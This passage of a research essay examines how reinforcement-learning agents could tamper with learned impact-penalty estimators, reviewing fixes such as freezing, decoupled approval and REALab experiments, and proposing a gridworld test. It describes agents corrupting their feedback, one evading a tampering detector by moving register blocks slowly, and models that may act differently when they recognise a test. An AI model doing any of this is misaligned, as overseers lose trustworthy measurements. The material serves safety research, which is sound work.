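Freezing the estimators ends the agent's influence on them but lets them become outdated. If the owners fit new locks, the robot's estimates won't account for them until someone collects more data. Collecting new data on a schedule fixed in advance keeps the timing outside the agent's control. If the engineers instead collect data whenever the robot seems too timid, the robot's behaviour affects its estimators again. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers would have to decide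 much of that process in advance.

### What the safe policy never tries

A safe policy in the grab example would presumably leave the master key alone, so its data would never change the estimate for taking the key. If that estimate starts at 5, the same as for the no-op, the registered penalty stays at zero however long the policy runs. The robot then takes the key in every episode for a registered reward of 0.5, although the true penalised reward is −0.17. The penalty is as wrong as successful tampering could make it, without any tampering having occurred.

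The agent's own experience would have corrected this error after two attempts, but the rule that excludes false data also excludes these accurate records. Everitt and colleagues note the same drawback for reward functions, where a counterfactual learner may ignore a real update that would not have happened under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$.

A different starting value doesn't solve the problem. If the estimate starts at 10, the robot leaves the key alone, but only because the designers guessed correctly. For any action the safe policy never tries, the starting value amounts to a handwritten rule, and impact penalties were supposed to make such rules unnecessary.

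The data-collection policy therefore has to take some powerful actions. Two records of taking the key and opening the doors would be enough here, but random exploration may not provide them. If a random policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per episode of picking up the key and reaching a door, it has only about a 12% chance of doing so at least twice in 6,000 episodes, the length of a training run in *Conservative Agency*.

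A policy that seeks out auxiliary reward would find the doors sooner, but it would also make the robot try to gain access to the building. The designers could run this policy under supervision in an empty warehouse, or record a human worker using the key if the worker's actions correspond closely enough to the robot's. Both options require someone to suspect that the key matters. Counting how often each action appears in the data would at least show which estimates are guesses, and the designers could forbid the actions behind those estimates until they had better data.

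### Asking about actions the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) still trains the agent on its ordinary experience but changes which action the feedback concerns. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks a supervisor how good the other, $k$, would have been. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the answer. The supervisor's approval already accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent maximises only immediate approval.

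Suppose useful work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. If the agent receives feedback on the action it takes, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1. If it instead receives feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and it tampers half the time, the scores for both work and tampering rise by 5 on average. Work then scores 6 and tampering scores 5, so the agent learns to do useful work.

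The proof for policy gradients is short. Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the true approval and $c_{s'}$ for the amount that tampering adds in the next state. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The corruption separates from the gradient because $a$ and $k$ are independent, and the last factor is always zero. The separation also requires the corruption to add the same amount to the answer for every $k$. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails, for example, if an action raises only its own rating.

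The Q-learning version needs a further correction. An agent whose policy favours tampering tampers more often and also asks about tampering more often, so those questions tend to coincide with inflated answers. Uesato and colleagues counter this by making updates smaller for actions the agent asks about more often. In a test with two actions, the corrected version favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs, compared with 15% without the correction.

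The main experiment took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which movable blocks store the feedback. The agent collected apples and could disturb the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
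| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learner with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The learner with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidental bumps. Approval with a short horizon accounts for most of the improvement, and decoupling for the rest. Decoupling addresses the incentive to manipulate approval for the current action, which Farquhar and colleagues could not rule out in short-horizon agents.

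On 1,000 small random problems, the decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80% of the approver's return every time, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35% of them. Decoupling had no clear benefit in a second REALab task, where tampering was at 1% to 3% for every approval agent, with or without it. The researchers had trained the approver for that task to avoid tampering, which probably left little for decoupling to improve. In the apple task, the approver was a network trained on the true rewards, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human supervisors, who make mistakes.

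Decoupling works better for approvals than for the transitions that train an impact estimator. A supervisor can judge an action the robot didn't take, but that action produced no transition to train on. The robot could produce one by taking the action, but then the data would depend on its behaviour. It could also use a simulator, but the simulator would already have to model the key correctly. Uesato and colleagues point out that supervisors have a similar difficulty, because they have to imagine the results of actions they never see.

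The assumption about corruption also fits poorly. The tampering that worked in the grab example was a false record about the master key, which changes the estimate for only one action. The AUP penalty depends on differences, so an error that added the same amount to every Q-value would cancel if the scale were fixed, but an error in one action's estimate does not.

Designers could instead ask supervisors to rate the impact of independently drawn actions and train the penalty on those ratings. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would bring back the human judgement that AUP's random auxiliary rewards were meant to replace.

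### False observations after training

Uninfluenceable training does not stop the agent from giving its estimators false inputs after training. A robot with accurate, frozen estimators could still cover the camera that supplies their input just before taking the master key.

One remedy is to compute the penalty from the agent's beliefs about the world. A robot that plans with a world model keeps a *belief state*, which summarises everything it has seen and done. After the robot covers the camera, it still believes that the key is within reach and would open the doors. An estimator that takes this belief state as input would output 10 for taking the key and 5 for the no-op, so the robot would gain nothing by covering the camera.

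Hibbard proposed this for utility functions. The agent would first learn a model of its environment, and the utility function would then apply to that model. Designers have to write the function before the model exists, so they describe what to look for, such as a particular person's health, and the agent finds the matching part of its model. The method fails if nothing matches. Even with a match, the agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate only while it needs them to earn utility. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and no longer benefits from observing.

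According to Everitt and colleagues, belief-based rewards require that the agent's observations sometimes reveal the facts that matter, because a model trained to predict observations is not trained to track anything that never affects them. In their version of rocks and diamonds with fake observations, the agent's view can become clear again, so tracking the real diamonds helps its model predict later observations. If a robot never observes whether a door is locked, its beliefs may contain nothing about locks, in which case a penalty computed from them will not account for the value of a key.

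The reward function must also match the way the world model represents beliefs. One world model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function designed for one would encourage the opposite behaviour with the other. Their Claim 8 is that an update-considering agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its world model. Under the conditions of Claim 9, an update-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model.

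If the impact estimators are frozen while the world model keeps improving, they may give wrong estimates for the new belief states. Designers could freeze both, or store the trusted records as raw observations and retrain the estimators on them whenever the world model changes.

### Choosing among the fixes

Everitt and colleagues note that many of these methods can work together. They suggest an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable process but ignores possible changes to that process when it plans. Such an agent would have no reason to stop its designers from switching to another process if the first one caused problems. For impact estimators, this would let engineers replace a poor data-collection policy.

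The table includes the fixes from earlier sections. SafeLife used freezing with impact penalties, though for other reasons. The use of the other fixes with impact penalties is inferred from work on rewards or from the worked examples.

| Fix | Channel it closes | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon training | Credit for lowering later penalties | An overseer can judge the long-term value of each action | Some loss of performance |
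| Current-estimator evaluation, update-ignoring | Plans that corrupt the estimators to score better later | The estimators affect the world only through the agent's choices | The agent acts on existing errors and doesn't guard against accidents |
| Update gate | False data that would change behaviour | The estimators are already accurate | It blocks valid corrections and needs extra computation |
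| Direct learning | False or selective data | The agent has a sound model of its sensors and surroundings | Exact calculation is rarely feasible |
| Separate data-collection policy | The agent's choice of what the estimators learn from | The agent can't alter the collector's surroundings or records | Untried actions keep their starting estimates |
| Freezing after training | All later training data | Nobody can overwrite the parameters, and conditions stay similar | Errors remain and estimates become outdated |
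| Decoupled feedback | Actions that inflate their own ratings | Tampering affects every answer equally | Someone must judge actions that never happened |
| Belief-based penalty | Faked observations | The world model tracks the relevant facts, and the estimators can read it | The estimators need retraining when the model changes |
| Averaging absolute changes | Deliberate ignorance | The probabilities of the different outcomes are correct | Each possibility needs its own estimates |

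## Testing a design for estimator tampering

Designers can't use the agent's reward to check whether a fix works, because successful tampering raises the reward. Ordinary simulators don't help much either, because they deliver rewards through a channel that no action can affect.

### Feedback inside the simulated world

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes the protected channel. Its 3D world stores each feedback value in a *register*, typically a pair of blocks (a base and an offset) whose distance apart along one axis is the value. If the agent pushes the offset block, the reading is wrong until the feedback program writes the next value. If it pushes the base block, every later reading is wrong, because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position.

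This lets the researchers measure tampering as the difference between the value the program wrote and the value the agent read. They also record the true return, which they calculate from the state of the simulation and never show to the agent. They need both measures because an agent with a low true return may just be bad at the task, and an agent that bumps into a register may still do the task well.

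The standard agent in the apple-collecting task ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and moved them. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the gap between written and observed feedback ever exceeded 10, the value of the largest apple. By this measure, the standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. An agent trained on step-by-step advice about the value of its actions instead collected apples until its route took it next to a register, then picked the register up.

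REALab would need changes before it could test impact estimators. A two-block register holds a single number, but an estimator may have thousands of parameters. An agent in REALab can shift all later feedback by a constant but can't permanently change the feedback for one action, which is what the robot in the grab example does to the estimate for the master key.

### Existing tests of impact penalties

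Nobody appears to have published a test of tampering with learned impact estimators. The closest is a gridworld called Offset, from *Conservative Agency*, in which Turner and colleagues tested whether agents would artificially reduce their measured penalty. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its destruction, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for rescuing it. Two of the seven agents, relative reachability and a variant of AUP, compared the world with what would have happened if they had never acted. They collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because an intact vase would have kept adding to their penalty. Putting it back changed the world itself, so the true penalty fell along with the measured one.

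Other work has found bad incentives in impact penalties without looking at the estimators. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that a penalty for departing from the starting state led agents to destroy newly appeared patterns. The essay *test cases for impact regularisation methods* collects situations that any such method should handle, none of which involves learned estimators. In one, a system foresees that its supervisor will assign a high-impact task tomorrow and can manipulate the supervisor into choosing a milder one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of AUP, none of them tampering: it requires computing auxiliary Q-functions, lacks a principled way to choose $\lambda$, and offers no guarantees about how often violations occur.

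Krakovna and colleagues estimated attainable utilities from the transitions their agents encountered, and judged the agents by a performance score hidden from them. Such a score can show that an agent did harm, but a tester also needs the exact attainable utilities to tell whether a corrupted estimator was responsible.

### A gridworld with exact values

This test is a new design based on the grab example, and its results are predicted, not measured. A robot starts in the middle of a corridor, with a hatch two squares to its right and a switch two squares to its left. The hatch holds the master key and opens only at step 8 of a 20-step episode. Taking the key gives a primary reward of 0.5. Each move has a penalty of 0.01, waiting has none, and there is no discounting. The single auxiliary reward comes at the last step and is 10 if the robot is in a locked room near the hatch and 5 otherwise.

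The key opens the room, so at step 8 the true auxiliary value is 10 for taking the key and 5 for the no-op, as in the grab example. The hatch has to close again because, if the key stayed within reach, a robot that waited could take it one step later, and even the exact penalty would be zero. One-step AUP failed the off-switch test for much the same reason.

With 15 squares, 20 time steps, and two settings each for the key and the switch, this world has at most 1,200 states. A computer can compute every value exactly by working backwards from the last step.

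At step 4, the estimator receives one record about taking the key. If the switch is off, the record gives the accurate target, 10. If the robot has pressed the switch, the target is 5.5. The learning rate is 1, the default in *Conservative Agency*, so the target replaces the old estimate. Half the runs start from an accurate estimate of 10 and half from a low one of 5.5. Each condition also has a version without the switch.

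The test compares five robots. The standard, update-considering and update-ignoring robots are planners that know the rules of this world, including what the record does. The gated robot is a standard planner with an update gate in front of its estimator, and the frozen robot's estimator does not use the record. The table gives each robot's predicted behaviour.

| Robot | Accurate start, no switch | Accurate start, switch | Low start, no switch | Low start, switch |
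|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | leaves the key | presses, takes the key | leaves the key | presses, takes the key |
| Update-considering | leaves the key | leaves the key | leaves the key | presses, takes the key |
| Update-ignoring | leaves the key | leaves the key | leaves the key | leaves the key |
| Gated | leaves the key | leaves the key | takes the key | takes the key |
| Frozen | leaves the key | leaves the key | takes the key | takes the key |

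If the testers used only accurate starting estimates, every robot except the standard one would pass. Starting with a low estimate shows that the update-considering robot blocks a legitimate correction, and that the gated and frozen robots take the key without touching the switch.

The update-ignoring robot passes all four versions, but a small change would expose its weakness. Suppose the testers add a harmless reward of 0.1 and put the switch on the shortest route to it, so that avoiding the switch reduces the total reward by 0.02. Starting from an accurate estimate, the update-ignoring robot walks over the switch on its way to the reward and later takes the key, while the update-considering robot takes the detour.

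Once the planners behave as predicted, the testers can replace them with the learning algorithm they intend to use. They should reset the estimates before each episode to preserve the starting condition. They should also run the test both with the switch's position visible to the agent and with it hidden, since a one-step Q-learner may tamper only if it can observe the effect. They should tune any settings by the hidden performance score, as Krakovna and colleagues did when choosing the weight of each penalty, because tuning by registered reward would favour the runs that tamper.

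### Signs of tampering

The testers should log the registered and true penalties at every step, for every available action. If they logged only the chosen action, a robot that ruined its estimator and then stood still would show no discrepancy, because the no-op always has a penalty of zero.

When the standard robot starts from an accurate estimate and presses the switch, the registered ratio of penalty to scale for taking the key falls from 1 to 0.1 at step 4, while the true ratio stays at 1. The robot then takes the key, which it would leave without the switch. As a result, its registered penalty at step 8 is 0.1 instead of 0, and its true penalty is 1 instead of 0.

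A low start produces a gap of 0.9 between the two penalties before the robot has done anything, so a gap alone does not prove tampering. Without the switch, the honest record closes the gap at step 4. If the gap stays open only when the robot has a switch to press, the switch is responsible.

The threshold for a significant gap should depend on how large a gap it takes to change the agent's behaviour. A cut-off of 10 made sense for blocks that a robot could carry across a room, but the robot in the grab example gains from taking the key as soon as its estimate drops from 10 to about 8.7.

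Testing whether the robots avoid informative states requires a different layout. The testers can remove the switch and the scheduled record, and put an inspection square on the direct route to the hatch. Crossing this square sends the estimator an honest record, and going round it takes two extra moves. From a low start, the standard and update-considering robots should go round, because the detour loses only 0.02 and preserves a registered reward of 0.433. The update-ignoring robot should walk across and then leave the key. In a control version where the square sends nothing, every robot that goes for the key should walk straight across.

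A robot that gives up reward to reach the switch probably has a reason to go there, and testers can measure how strong that reason is by deducting reward for each press. The standard robot makes six moves to reach the switch and then the hatch, so pressing gains it $0.433 - 0.06$, or about 0.37. It should stop pressing when the deduction exceeds that amount. If it keeps pressing at a deduction of 0.45, something other than the penalty is making it press.

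The testers should count how many honest corrections are available in the environment, how many reach the estimator and how many the gate admits. They should then check the penalty, in case the robot has cancelled a correction by also raising the no-op estimate.

### Telling an incentive from an accident

Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell whether an agent is actively tampering or just failing to keep its feedback mechanism working. They recommend comparing the agent's corruption and performance with a baseline agent's. In this gridworld, the testers can also change what the robot gains from the switch.

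*The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a suitable criterion for intent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

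For the robot, the testers can set the estimate for the key to 5.5 at step 4 whether or not the robot presses the switch. A robot that was pressing the switch to lower the penalty will now skip it and go straight to the hatch, saving four moves. The testers can also remove any benefit from pressing the switch by leaving it connected to the estimator but computing the robot's reward with the exact penalty. The same robot should then ignore both the switch and the key. If it still visits the switch as often as before, the visits have some other cause, such as the switch being on its route.

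The robot must be able to adapt to each change. A planner adapts immediately, but a trained policy may keep pressing the switch out of habit, so the testers should continue training it and train new agents from scratch under the changed rules. *The Reasons that Agents Act* includes the same caution. Its purely behavioural definition of intention matches the one based on an agent's beliefs only if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility.

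An action may also be worthwhile to an agent only if it produces several outcomes together. In the grab example with thirty estimators, the robot had to lower nine estimates before it gained from taking the key. If the testers guaranteed a low estimate from only one estimator, the robot would still press a switch that lowered the rest, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the penalty did not influence it. They should simultaneously change all the estimates that the switch affects.

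### What a pass leaves open

An agent may pass because it never discovered the switch. When Kumar and colleagues put the registers too far from the apples, their agents did not explore enough to learn about tampering, and the researchers had to adjust the distance. Testers can check for this by training a copy of the agent with a reward of 1 for pressing the switch. If the copy doesn't learn to press it, the original agent's pass is very weak evidence that the design prevents tampering.

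Raising the reward for the key makes the test more sensitive. Suppose pressing the switch works only some of the time and the robot can't see the result. With a reward of 0.5, and ignoring the cost of moves, the robot gains by trying only if the chance of success is above about 28%. With a reward of 0.66, an honest robot would still leave the key, because the penalised reward for taking it is −0.01, but a robot willing to tamper would gain if the chance were above about 2%. The testers could then detect the tendency to tamper even while most attempts still fail. Small errors in the estimates could also lead honest robots to take the key, so the version without the switch becomes more important.

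The number of runs limits how confidently a test can rule out tampering. Opryshko and colleagues used 10 random seeds for each method, a common choice. If none of 10 runs tampers, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take 299 runs without tampering, which is practical in a gridworld but not for a large model.

More capable agents may fail a test that weaker ones pass. In the news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training increased the shifts in users only among systems with an accuracy above 60%. Less accurate systems caused smaller shifts with population-based training than without it, so anyone who tested only those systems would have concluded that the method was safe.

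Uesato and colleagues saw a safeguard against tampering fail during training. They trained a neural network to detect tampering and tested it on an agent it had not seen before, where it caught every episode that involved tampering. They then used it to penalise a new agent and to end episodes early. The new agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks of a register, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the early ending. A test early in training would not have revealed this failure. The failure is also a reason for designers not to include the measurements they use to judge an agent in its reward.

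In the gridworld, a single switch represents many possible channels for tampering. REALab is more complex, but Kumar and colleagues still call it a "valid but incomplete unit test" because the real world offers far more ways to tamper than a few movable blocks do. They would be very wary of deploying a design that failed in REALab, but they don't treat success there as evidence of safety elsewhere. They also note that agents in REALab could complete their tasks without noticing the registers, whereas in many real applications the task brings the agent into contact with its feedback. A warehouse robot produces its estimators' data through its ordinary work, so it would have many more chances to discover tampering by accident.

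Outside a gridworld, testers can't compute the true penalty, and measuring it may be expensive. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an AI trading firm that inflates the recorded value of assets that are hard to price. The owners could expose the fraud by selling everything, but regular sales would cost too much. Similarly, people could test the warehouse robot's estimates by taking the key themselves at unannounced times and seeing which doors it opens, but each test would cover only one key on one day.

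Language models are also difficult to test this way, because a corridor with a switch that corrupts training data looks very much like a test, and a model that recognizes this might leave the switch alone for that reason.
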